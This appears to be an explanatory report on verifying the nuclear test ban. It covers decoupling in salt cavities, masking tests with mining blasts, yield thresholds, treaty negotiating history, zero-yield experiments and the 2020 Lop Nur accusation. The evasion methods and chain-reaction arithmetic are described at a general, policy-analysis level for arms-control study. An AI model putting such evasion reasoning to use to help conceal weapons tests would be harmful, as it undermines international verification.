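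These critics have a reasonable case. Multiplying the National Research Council's threshold of 90 to 220 tons for Asia, Europe and North Africa by 70 gives about 6 to 15 kilotons. The much lower thresholds apply only to a few closely watched places, most of which have no thick salt. A state with salt elsewhere could therefore hide a larger test than the figures for Novaya Zemlya suggest. It would still need to reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 70 at several kilotons, which nobody has done, and keep the gas underground.

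At about 1 kiloton, the disagreement is smaller. Kitov believes that a state could hide such a test in a salt cavity 40 metres across, and the National Academy of Sciences accepts that this might work. The engineering is much easier for smaller tests. A test of a tenth of a kiloton needs a cavity only about 20 metres across, and if the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of 70, the explosion would look like one of 1.4 tons. In most places on Earth, distant sensors can't rule out a test that looks that small.

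### Mines and earthquakes

Mining companies set off explosions every day, and a tester could try to hide a nuclear explosion among them. American mines use about 2 million tons of explosives a year. But a mine normally fires a large blast as many small charges, with short delays between them, because this breaks rock more efficiently. The waves from the charges only partly overlap, so they are weaker than those from a single explosion of the same total size. The National Academy of Sciences estimates that such a blast could hide a packed nuclear explosion with at most a tenth of the blast's yield.

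A packed 1-kiloton test would therefore need a mine blast of 10 kilotons. If the tester also decoupled the device, reducing its seismic signal by a factor of 70, about 140 tons of mining explosives would be enough by the same rule. Combining the two methods looks more promising in theory, but the tester would need a suitable cavity near a working mine and would still have to contain the gas. Firing all the mining explosives at once would hide a larger test, but such blasts are rare enough to look suspicious.

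Analysts can usually distinguish a series of small charges from one large explosion using seismometers near the mine. The treaty also provides for voluntary reports by states of single chemical explosions of 300 tons or more, but other states cannot easily check these reports.

Hiding a nuclear test during a large earthquake is much harder than it was when monitors relied on distant stations. High frequencies fade as waves from a distant earthquake travel through the Earth, but those from a small explosion near a station still reach it. Filtering out the low frequencies can therefore reveal the explosion even during a very large earthquake. The National Research Council says that, apart from keeping a test too small to detect, cavities and mine blasts are the only ways of cheating that deserve serious discussion.

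### How the idea shaped the test-ban debate

Latter and his colleagues published their method in March 1959, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a test ban in Geneva. The negotiators had been using the experts' 1958 plan for a network that could detect explosions of about 5 kilotons. If the decoupling factor was 700, that network might miss a test of 3.5 megatons. Berkner's panel, whose members included Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe, doubted that anyone could build a cavity large enough for such a test. It was confident only that a tester could weaken the waves by a factor of ten or more. It called for a series of experiments that would end with full-scale nuclear explosions.

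All three governments had stopped testing in late 1958, so the nuclear experiment needed to show whether a ban was enforceable would have broken the moratorium. The United States presented the cavity method at the Geneva talks anyway, relying first on theory and then on the Cowboy results. By March 1960, Latter was saying that engineers could build cavities for 100-kiloton explosions.

Pierce Corden recounts that the method became a concern in the negotiations. In 1962 the United States insisted on seismic stations inside the Soviet Union and on inspections of suspicious events. The talks failed, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. Latter's idea was not the only reason, because the two sides also disagreed about how to tell small earthquakes from ordinary explosions set off without a cavity. But the possibility of hiding a test in a cavity made every proposed network look inadequate,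 and better seismometers alone could not fully solve that problem.

The largest test that a cavity could hide is now less than a thousandth of the 1959 figure. Multiplying the National Academy of Sciences' lowest detection threshold, 30 tons, by Sterling's factor gives about 2 kilotons. The decoupling factor fell tenfold, from 700 to about 70, while the detection threshold fell more than 150-fold, so better monitoring accounts for most of the change.

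Political doubts about small tests lasted longer. A few days after Senate leaders scheduled the 1999 vote on the CTBT, the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not precisely monitor low-level testing. FAS (2000), which argues that the United States could meet its verification goals, calls the story one of the most damaging to ratification.

The evidence on decoupled nuclear explosions is still surprisingly sparse after fifty years of argument, according to the National Research Council. While the United States was still testing, it did not consider such experiments important enough to fund, except at very small yields. More recently, American officials have said that China decoupled a test in June 2020. China calls the claim "entirely unfounded", according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026).

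## How small a test would matter, and how sure must verification be?

Any monitoring network will miss an explosion that is small enough or well enough muffled. Supporters of a test ban accept this, but argue that a network only has to catch tests at or above the militarily significant yield, which is the smallest yield that would give a cheating state an important weapon advantage. If a state can't hide a test that large, it has little reason to cheat. A typical version of the argument, published in the Foreign Service Journal (2009), is that no cheater could be confident of hiding an explosion "sufficient to threaten U.S. security".

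Seismologists can estimate how large a test a state could hide, but whether a test of that size would matter depends on what weapon designers can learn from it and on what rival governments fear.

### What a state can learn at each yield

The simplest nuclear weapons use only fission. In an implosion weapon, explosives squeeze plutonium or uranium inward. Designers can boost such a weapon by putting a little deuterium and tritium (heavy forms of hydrogen) in the middle. The fission reaction heats this gas until it fuses, and the fusion releases neutrons that split much more of the metal. A thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion, called the primary, to set off a separate fusion stage.

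Designers also test for safety. A weapon is one-point safe if it releases almost no nuclear energy when an accident sets off its explosive at a single point. The American limit for that release is the equivalent of about 2 kilograms of explosive.

In 2012 the National Research Council summarised what states could achieve with tests of different sizes:

| Yield | State with little test experience | Experienced state | Can the state hide the test? |
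|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ton | Practise weapon-physics experiments | Test one-point safety, check some unboosted designs, answer some questions about existing weapons | Probably |
| 1–100 tons | Test one-point safety, work on unboosted designs | Develop weapons with yields well below 1 kiloton | Perhaps, depending on the place |
| 100 tons–1 kiloton | Work on better implosion designs, gain confidence in some small weapons | Prove compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton, check some untested implosion designs | Probably not, unless it muffles the test |
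| 1–10 kilotons | Begin work on low-yield boosted weapons, eventually test some low-yield thermonuclear weapons | Develop and fully test both | Unlikely |
| Above 10 kilotons | Eventually develop full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | Develop new versions of these and advanced strategic weapons | No |

An experienced state can learn more from a small test because it can compare the result with those of its earlier tests. The Soviet Union carried out 715 tests and China 45. But experienced states also have less to gain. According to the National Academy of Sciences, Russia might partly develop a new primary with a hidden 1-kiloton test, but it would then have to test the primary together with a fusion stage, at a yield far too large to hide. Even if Russia succeeded, the new weapon would perform much like those it already has. China had more room for improvement in 2002, when the academy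 made this assessment. Further tests might have helped it make lighter warheads, so that one missile could carry several, but it could also have achieved this with designs it had already tested.

A country new to nuclear weapons could gain more from testing than an experienced one, but it would learn less from small tests. It could build a crude weapon without testing. South Africa built six uranium weapons without testing one, and the academy thinks a technically competent state could copy the Nagasaki bomb with some confidence. But that bomb weighed about 4 tonnes, and the common Scud missile can carry only 1 tonne. A series of tests at 1 or 2 kilotons might help a new nuclear state make a lighter and more efficient weapon, but the state would be worse at hiding them than Russia or China. Very small tests would also drain its supply of plutonium or uranium, because each one uses almost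 as much as a complete weapon.

The National Research Council concludes that Russia and China probably couldn't deploy strategic weapons outside the range of their test experience without several tests of more than a kiloton each. Other states would need similar tests to trust a thermonuclear weapon. The need for a series makes cheating riskier. If a state has a probability p of hiding each test, its chance of hiding all n of them is

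pⁿ

With p at 90%, the chance falls to 81% for two tests, 59% for five and 35% for ten. This calculation assumes that each test's outcome is independent of the others. A state that had found a very good site might do better, while a leak at the first test might expose all the later ones.

Some states may need only one test. An experienced state could use it to confirm that it has fixed a faulty warhead, and a beginner could use it to show that its first implosion weapon works. India and Pakistan became nuclear powers of regional importance with only a few tests each. The National Research Council thinks that beginners are the most likely to decide that a single test of several kilotons is worth the risk.

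The answer also depends on whose security is at stake. The National Research Council mainly considered whether hidden foreign tests would force the United States to resume testing, and found no case in which they would. Russia's neighbours might worry about much smaller weapons. Some members of the Russian weapons establishment have publicly called for thousands of new battlefield weapons with yields of perhaps 10 to 100 tons. The National Academy of Sciences believes that Russia could develop a 10-ton weapon using only tests of a few kilograms, which no network would detect. The National Research Council accepts that such weapons could threaten American allies, but points out that Russia could almost certainly build them from old designs without testing. A test ban therefore can't remove this threat, and secret tests would add little to it.

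The size of a hidden test matters in the current dispute between the United States and China. An American official said in February 2026 that China had been preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) uses the 2012 table to explain what China could gain. Tests of that size could help it improve implosion designs and confirm that compact weapons work. An experiment that barely produced a chain reaction would be useful mainly for safety and for checking some designs and computer models.

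### Catching every violation or catching the important ones

No test ban can meet a standard that requires monitors to catch every violation. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a study from the Livermore weapons laboratory, found that even a dense network of seismic arrays inside the suspected country could not guarantee the identification of every underground explosion. The study left each nation to judge how much risk to accept.

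American governments have instead used a standard called effective verification. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, defined it at Senate hearings in 1988 on the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles. As *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* reports, he argued that it could not keep a useful secret force for long, because it could not flight-test the missiles and would come to doubt that they worked.

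This standard is fairly easy to meet for nuclear tests because a state that has tested a new design still needs years to manufacture and deploy the weapon. A laboratory result that confirms a test after two months still leaves time to respond.

Deciding what counts as militarily significant is harder. In 1992 James Baker, then secretary of state, repeated Nitze's definition but added that monitors should also be able to detect patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger. This addition matters a lot for a comprehensive test ban, because a state could carry out a long series of tests below 1 ton, none of which would matter much on its own or show up on distant seismometers. The CTBT might therefore meet Nitze's standard but not Baker's.

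People who agreed that a violation had taken place have also disagreed about its significance. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complained that officials had dismissed Soviet violations as irrelevant because the advantages were supposedly small. It called many of them militarily significant, including the installation of missile-tracking radar. The physicist David Hafemeister, who worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, agrees that a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. But he argues in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that it was not militarily significant, because it would have been little help in shooting down American missiles.

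When the Senate approved a treaty on long-range missiles in 1992, it sought a more systematic answer by requiring the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. According to Hafemeister, who helped draw up the requirement, the resulting report had 11 pages on violations, a little over two on compliance and just over one comparing them. The administration also dropped the words "military significance" from the title. Hafemeister is not a neutral judge of the report, given his role, but the page counts support his complaint.

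The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that better instruments can't settle such arguments, because calling a treaty verifiable also requires judging how likely the other side is to cheat, how much harm undetected cheating would do and how much the treaty is worth. A test ban could still be in the national interest if its benefits outweighed the harm from undetected tests. SIPRI adds that people who disagree about verification often really disagree about whether they want arms control at all.

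### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 began with the Geneva experts' plan for a monitoring network and for inspections of events the network could not identify. Within months, the plan looked too optimistic. American scientists studied recordings of the October 1958 underground tests in Nevada and found that the direction of the first ground movement was harder to see than the experts had assumed. Latter's proposal to hide tests in cavities added to the doubts.

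In February 1960, the United States proposed banning only the tests that a network could monitor. The treaty would have banned underground explosions above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American officials took to mean about 20 kilotons. Seismometers measure magnitude directly, so neither side would have had to estimate yields. But the limit would have allowed larger tests in Nevada than in Kazakhstan. By the formulas seismologists now use, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to roughly 9 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 kilotons in Kazakhstan, although magnitude scales have changed since 1960.

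The Soviet Union accepted the limit in March on condition that all three governments also stopped smaller tests while scientists studied how to detect them. The United States and Britain agreed to a temporary pause. A summit in Paris that May might have settled the remaining differences, but it collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

The two sides also argued about how many inspections to allow each year. The United States at first wanted 20 in the Soviet Union, which offered three. By early 1963, the United States had gradually lowered its demand to seven, partly because new research showed that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes than American officials had thought. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, refused to go above three. He suspected that inspectors would spy, and thought President Kennedy needed the visits mainly to get a treaty through the Senate.

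A hypothetical example shows what was at stake. Suppose that the network left 70 unexplained events in the Soviet Union each year and that inspectors chose among them at random. With seven inspections, they would have a 10% chance of visiting the site of any particular secret test. With three, they would have about a 4% chance. If the Soviet Union carried out m secret tests in a year, the chance of inspecting at least one would be roughly

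1 − (1 − inspections / unexplained events)ᵐ

For five tests, this is about 40% with seven inspections and 20% with three. In practice, inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious events, which would have improved their chances. Whether 20% or 40% was enough depended on how much risk would deter the Soviet leadership, and the negotiators had no agreed way to judge that. They also did not agree on how an inspection would work.

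The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. It had no international monitoring system and relied on the nuclear powers' own instruments, an arrangement that the National Academy of Sciences says seemed to satisfy other countries at the time. The United States had worried that the Soviet Union might learn something from a few small, secret tests, yet the treaty allowed both countries to carry out as many large underground tests as they liked. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment observed that neither this treaty nor the later limit of 150 kilotons had prevented the development of new types of warhead.

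### The 150-kiloton dispute

During the 1980s, the American government accused the Soviet Union of testing above the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The accusation depended mainly on how analysts corrected for differences in the rock beneath the two countries' test sites. The older, colder rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits P waves better than the hot rock deep under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion produced a larger seismic magnitude than an American one of the same yield.

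Seismologists call this difference the bias between the two sites. With the formulas given earlier, it is

4.45 − 4.05 = 0.40 magnitude units

If analysts correct for too little of it, they overestimate the Soviet yield:

estimated yield = true yield × 10^((true bias − assumed bias) / 0.75)

For a legal Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, the results would be:

| Bias that analysts assume | Yield they estimate |
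|---|---|
| 0 | 510 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 280 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |

Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that the six agencies on the government's committee split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the office of the defence secretary and the arms control agency thought it had, while the State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA did not. Reagan charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation. According to Hafemeister, the government was using much too low a bias, although the geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes had already argued for a higher one.

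The two governments collected better evidence in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which they lowered a cable into a hole near the device and sent electrical pulses along the cable. When the device exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, so each pulse came back sooner than the last. The timing showed how fast the shock wave was spreading, and therefore how powerful the explosion was.

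This measurement didn't depend on distant rock, so scientists could use it to check the constant in the seismic formula for each test site. The Soviet Union also disclosed the yields of five earlier tests, so American analysts could check more than one explosion. In 1990 President Bush withdrew the charge, and the Senate approved the treaty 16 years after it was signed.

Hafemeister thinks the charge was political from the start, and that officials wanted to relieve the pressure on the United States to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's proposed complete test ban. He took part in the dispute on the side that turned out to be right, so he may be too hard on his opponents. But the scientific case for a larger bias was available before the charge, and the government accepted it only after putting its own cable in the ground.

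Even if some Soviet tests had reached 200 kilotons, anyone applying Nitze's definition would have had to show what advantage the Soviet Union gained from the extra 50 kilotons. The public charge was only that the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit.

The Senate approved the treaty together with detailed new rules that let each side take measurements at the other's test site. This was the most accurate way to check the 150-kiloton limit, and it required a state's permission to work right beside its bomb. *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban* concludes that the rules met the standard of effective verification. But following them cost a significant fraction of what the tests themselves cost and risked exposing secrets, and the rules' detail could cause new disputes.

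### The Senate vote of 1999

President Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in September 1997. According to the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, he described it in his letter as "effectively verifiable" through American intelligence, the treaty's own verification system and diplomacy together. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the treaty and held no hearings on it for two years. In the autumn of 1999, Republican leaders scheduled a vote to be held within days.

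The Senate did little to examine the technical questions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United States and CTBT* reports that the Foreign Relations Committee spent one day on treaty hearings and heard no scientists testify about what the monitoring system could detect. As defeat became likely, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking their leaders to postpone the vote. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the signers feared that the Senate would not judge the treaty on its merits. Senator James Inhofe stayed in the chamber throughout the debate to object to any attempt at a delay.

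On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, with 67 votes needed for approval. Opponents doubted that the United States could verify the treaty and worried about what undetected cheating might achieve. They also doubted that it could maintain its own weapons without testing, as Corden recounts. These doubts reinforced each other, because a senator who believed that American weapons would decay under a ban had more reason to fear even a small Russian test programme.

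Test-ban supporters had already observed in *Low Threshold Test Ban*, a 1987 article, that as monitoring improved, opponents were putting more emphasis on the reliability, safety and further development of American weapons. Better seismometers could not resolve those concerns. Verification may have been decisive for some senators, but a perfect monitoring network would not have won over everyone who voted no.

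The Senate also voted before it had a public, systematic account of what a cheating state could learn at each yield. The Clinton administration asked for one afterwards, as part of a review led by General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The National Academy of Sciences published the first such account, a table, in 2002, and the National Research Council updated it ten years later. The update did not end the disagreement, and the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. In April 2012, less than two weeks after the new table came out, the Heritage Foundation held a discussion with three defence experts who still had doubts about the treaty, published as Robinson, Foster and Scheber's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2012).

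Senators have sometimes accepted much weaker verification. Jon Kyl, a leading Republican opponent of the CTBT, called effective verification and enforcement "minimally necessary for sensible treaties", according to the Arms Control Association. But in 2003 the Senate approved a treaty with Russia that reduced long-range nuclear weapons and contained no verification measures of its own. Paula DeSutter, the State Department official responsible for verification, later said that the treaty was not effectively verifiable. The Arms Control Association's *The Bush Administration and Verification* reports that she thought this mattered little because relations with Russia had become friendlier.

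## What does a zero-yield ban leave allowed?

The CTBT bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but it doesn't define a nuclear explosion. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain all interpret this as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). This interpretation, called zero yield, still allows weapon laboratories to fire chemical explosives at plutonium, as long as the chain reaction dies out, and to run any computer simulation.

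### Subcritical and supercritical

Physicists describe a chain reaction by a number k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the material is subcritical and the reaction dies out. N starting fissions then lead to a total of

N / (1 − k)

fissions, which is 100 for each starting fission if k is 0.99. If k is above 1, the material is supercritical, and the reaction grows until the material flies apart. After n generations the total is

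N × (kⁿ − 1) / (k − 1)

A subcritical experiment therefore releases some nuclear energy. With a million starting fissions and a k of 0.99, it releases about three thousandths of a joule, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling 30 centimetres. An experiment with a k of 1.01 for 100 generations would break the treaty, even though it would release only 1.7 times as much energy.

Hydronuclear experiments slightly exceed the zero-yield limit. The laboratory fires a weapon's chemical explosive but typically uses less plutonium than a real weapon contains, so the material becomes only slightly supercritical. The nuclear yield may be no more than the equivalent of a few kilograms of TNT. Fissioning about a tenth of a milligram of plutonium produces a yield of 1.8 kilograms.

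Hydronuclear experiments need care because a chain reaction grows so fast. In a real weapon, the number of fissions doubles every hundredth of a microsecond, so a yield equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT would grow to almost a kiloton in 19 more doublings, or about a fifth of a microsecond. American scientists did all their hydronuclear experiments underground, partly in case the yield was larger than they expected.

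No distant sensor can show whether an experiment broke the ban. The chemical explosive shakes the ground in either case, and it may release more energy than the nuclear reaction. Even at closely watched Novaya Zemlya, a state could probably hide a test of 2 tons, which is more than a thousand times the yield of a 1.8-kilogram experiment. A sealed chamber deep underground also traps the radioactive gas. The treaty therefore bans tests much smaller than its monitoring system can detect.

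### How the negotiators arrived at zero

When the talks began in Geneva in January 1994, the nuclear powers wanted to keep some small tests. They bargained over the permitted yield in private. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) give similar accounts of what each one wanted:

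| State | Largest yield it wanted to allow |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms (4 pounds) |
| Britain | About 45 kilograms |
| Russia | 10 tons |
| France | 100–300 tons |
| China | Officially none, but reportedly about 500 tons if there had to be a limit |

The American figure was the existing limit for one-point safety, a yield that an accident had to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding. The United States called this limit "zero" and hoped that the five powers would agree separately to allow tests up to it. The others objected that the United States had good enough technology to learn a lot about weapon design from such small tests. States with less advanced technology wanted larger yields, so any limit would have favoured some of the five over the others.

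Four of the five also avoided a definition of a nuclear explosion, because vague wording would leave room for small tests. China wanted precise wording that banned any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy". It also wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, which other states feared governments would use to develop bombs. In June 1995 India proposed a ban on any release of nuclear energy from compressing nuclear material. This would have ruled out hydronuclear experiments, but also laser fusion, which India wanted to develop. Most states preferred the general wording that Australia had proposed in March, which became the treaty's text.

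In 1994, many states without nuclear weapons would have tolerated hydronuclear experiments in return for a quick treaty. They became much less willing in the spring of 1995. On 11 May they agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, and so lost much of their influence over the nuclear powers. China tested a weapon four days later. In June France announced up to eight more tests, and protesters around the world boycotted French wine. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the Pentagon, meanwhile, was asking for tests with yields of up to 500 tons over the next decade to check on defective weapons.

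The US Department of Energy had asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether small tests were necessary. JASON's report, published on 4 August, concluded that tests below a kiloton would do little to keep existing weapons safe. France accepted a complete ban on 10 August. A day later, Clinton (1995) announced in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* that the United States would seek a zero-yield treaty. According to the Acronym Institute, he had little room for compromise because China would not accept four pounds as zero. The limit had to be either a true zero or high enough that states without nuclear weapons would reject it.

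During the talks in 1994, people who wanted to allow hydronuclear experiments pointed out that nobody could verify a ban on them. By 1995, their opponents were arguing that allowing the experiments would make verification harder, because a laboratory prepares one at a test site in much the same way as a larger test. Another practical advantage of a zero-yield ban is that monitors only have to show that an explosion was nuclear. Under a 500-ton limit, they would have to measure the yield of every suspicious explosion, which is very uncertain for small tests.

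Clinton attached six conditions to his decision, including generous funding for the weapon laboratories, an ability to resume testing, and a right to leave the treaty if the government lost confidence in an important type of weapon. Britain accepted zero yield that September. China agreed in March 1996 to drop its phrase about releasing nuclear energy, and Russia formally accepted the ban in May. China later gave up the exception it wanted for peaceful explosions in return for a clause that lets the treaty's members reconsider the matter. Members could allow such explosions only by unanimously amending the treaty.

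### Do Russia and China read the ban differently?

American officials have publicly questioned Russian and Chinese compliance with the zero-yield standard since 2019, when the Defense Intelligence Agency made an allegation against Russia. The State Department then assessed in its annual arms control report that Russia had carried out experiments above zero yield in the past, but could not confirm any in 2019. It also raised questions about China's activities. The department repeated its charge against Russia in 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump* (2025), and again in 2024. Nobody has independently confirmed these accusations.

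One explanation, offered by critics of the treaty, is that Russia and China never agreed to the American reading. The lack of a definition makes this plausible. So does Russia's behaviour in the talks, where its government was furious about the American decision and took nine months to accept it formally.

But the negotiating record weighs against this explanation. When Russia's ambassador accepted the ban on 14 May 1996, he said it would cover all nuclear explosions "without any 'thresholds'". President Yeltsin had told reporters in April that the treaty would ban tests of "any size". China had officially opposed a minimum yield throughout the negotiations. Stephen Ledogar, the treaty's chief American negotiator, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in October 1999 that Russia and the other nuclear powers had committed themselves to banning hydronuclear experiments while allowing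 subcritical ones.

This record can't show whether Russia has kept its promise. If the American assessment is right, Russia more likely broke a rule it understood than followed a different one. Clearer treaty language would then have made little difference, because the hard part is finding out what happened underground.

### Weapon work without nuclear tests

The United States carries out subcritical experiments in tunnels about 300 metres below the Nevada desert. It originally developed the tunnels for low-yield nuclear explosions. In a typical experiment, scientists put plutonium and chemical explosive into a sealed steel vessel, set off the explosive and measure how the metal moves. NNSS, the organisation responsible for the former test site, reports that an experiment in May 2024 had more than 200 instrument channels. It was the 34th subcritical experiment since American nuclear tests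 ended in 1992, an average of a little over one a year. The government plans about three a year by 2030.

The results go into computer models of nuclear weapons. Haynes directs the Nevada work of Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, and once ran such simulations. He says in *The Nevada issue* (2025) that he learned how easily they can give wrong answers. Scientists therefore check the models against new experiments and against data from the 928 nuclear tests in Nevada.

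A subcritical experiment shows how ageing plutonium behaves under a sudden shock, or whether a replacement part works as the old one did. It can't show how a chain reaction would grow, or whether the fusion fuel in a boosted weapon would burn. For that, scientists have to rely on models and old test data.

Laser fusion partly makes up for the loss of nuclear tests. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers heat and compress a capsule of hydrogen smaller than a pea until the hydrogen fuses. In December 2022 one capsule released 3.15 million joules, as much energy as 0.75 kilograms of TNT. This is more than a third of the hydronuclear limit that the United States gave up in 1995, but the treaty's members treat laser fusion as laboratory research, not as a nuclear explosion. Scientists can use it to study fusion under conditions similar to those inside a weapon, but experiments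 on such a small capsule can't establish whether a whole weapon works.

These methods have maintained existing weapons for longer than many people expected. During the treaty talks, the Department of Energy would vouch for the arsenal's reliability for only ten years, so the United States asked for the right to leave the treaty easily after those ten years. It withdrew this request in 1995. In 2024 a senior NNSA official said there was still "no technical need" to return to nuclear tests. But the further a new design departs from tested weapons, the less scientists can confirm about it from old test data.

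Russia has reportedly carried out subcritical experiments since 1998. Satellite pictures show that it has also expanded its facilities at Novaya Zemlya and that China has dug new tunnels at Lop Nur. The pictures don't show whether either country is complying, because legal and illegal experiments need similar tunnels, cables and instruments. The Nevada tunnels would look much the same from above if the United States were using them for hydronuclear tests.

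### India's objection

India argued that a ban on explosions alone would let advanced states keep improving their weapons by other means. By 1996 the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and India had conducted one. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who later became prime minister, told the United Nations in October 1995 that developing new warheads under the ban would go against its spirit. A month later, the US Department of Energy announced its programme of subcritical experiments, which seemed to support his argument.

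Other countries had similar worries. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the first year of talks, said that technologically advanced states tend to ban an activity once they no longer need it. France soon did much as he described, carrying out six final tests, partly to collect the data it would need once it stopped testing, and then closing its test sites. Indonesia proposed banning computer simulations as well, a ban that would have been even harder to monitor than one on hydronuclear tests.

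India demanded that the treaty take effect only with a commitment to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years. UNIDIR suggests that India was preparing a reason to reject the treaty. Newspapers had reported apparent preparations at an Indian test site in late 1995, and India did test in 1998. But India's motives don't make the objection wrong. American experts who oppose new tests made the same point to Losey (2025), in *Experts*, saying that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up.

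The treaty responds to India mostly in its preamble, which says that ending nuclear explosions will constrain the improvement of nuclear weapons. The binding articles don't forbid states from improving their weapons in other ways.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

In late October 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the order was confusing because that department doesn't test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, through experiments such as those in Nevada. Some people thought Trump meant missiles, which the armed forces do test.

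Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the tests would be "noncritical explosions" that checked the other parts of a weapon. If so, the United States would only be continuing work it had done for decades. But Trump told CBS that Russia and China were secretly testing nuclear weapons and that he didn't want the United States to be the only country that didn't test.

In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, gave a different explanation. He said the United States would not return to huge explosions in the atmosphere, but that "equal basis" meant responding to what China and Russia had already done. He named no date and left the decision to Trump. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, took this to mean that the United States was ready to conduct low-yield nuclear tests. Yeaw called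 the CTBT a "fig leaf" if its monitors could not detect explosions that were still useful to weapon designers.

According to Yeaw, the size of an American test would depend on intelligence that other countries can't check. If American officials believe that Russia has carried out hydronuclear experiments, an equal test might release the energy of a few kilograms of TNT. American officials have also accused China of preparing tests of hundreds of tons, which would justify a far larger American test.

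Even the smaller test would contradict a position the United States took in 2016. It joined the other four powers in saying that any nuclear test explosion would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty", according to Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). International law requires a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose, even before the treaty is in force.

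By mid-November 2026 the United States had not announced a nuclear test explosion. The chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September was an experiment in detecting other countries' tests. Russia says it will test only if another state does first. Mikhail Ulyanov, its ambassador to international organisations in Vienna, told Kommersant in November that Russia would have to respond to a test by the United States or anyone else. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that he also thought it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests altogether. China says it is keeping its own moratorium.

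### Opening the test sites

States could reduce the suspicion by letting one another watch. During the treaty talks, Iran proposed closing all test sites, but the United States refused, saying they were also research laboratories. In 2005, the Arms Control Association and other private groups suggested that the nuclear powers instead take steps to show that their work at these sites was legal, but some governments called this premature.

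In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, said that the United States was open to a system in which countries would bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments. A 1.8-kilogram hydronuclear test produces more than a billion times as many fissions as the subcritical example described earlier, so a detector beside the vessel could easily tell them apart. Experiments very close to the zero-yield limit would be harder to judge, and a host might worry that the measurements would reveal its weapon designs.

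Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported in October 2026 that American and Chinese officials had informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. According to one person familiar with the talks, China raised the idea first. The officials discussed weapon laboratories, and the United States was willing to talk about test sites too. Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits when they met in September. If visits to test sites begin, the two governments will still have to agree which tunnels visitors may enter and what they may measure, and visitors will learn little about experiments the host carries out when they are away.

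## What happens when a signal is too weak to settle an accusation?

On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test near Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. The public evidence is a pair of seismic signals so weak that independent seismologists can't tell whether they came from a nuclear device, a chemical explosion or a small earthquake. China denies the charge. Similar disputes followed a flash of light in 1979, a tremor under the Kara Sea in 1997 and traces of radioactivity near North Korea in 2010. Experts broadly agree on the cause only in the Kara Sea case.

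### The accusation against China

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, made the accusation at the disarmament conference in Geneva. He gave the date of one test and said China had used decoupling to hide its explosions. According to Liang, the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its CTBT obligations. In 2019 it had said only that China "probably carried out" weapon-related tests or experiments.

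DiNanno also said that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He gave no yield for the 2020 test, but reports soon combined the two claims, describing tests "in the hundreds of tonnes" on 22 June 2020. Floyd responded to these reports the same day, saying that the monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. Five days later Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests.

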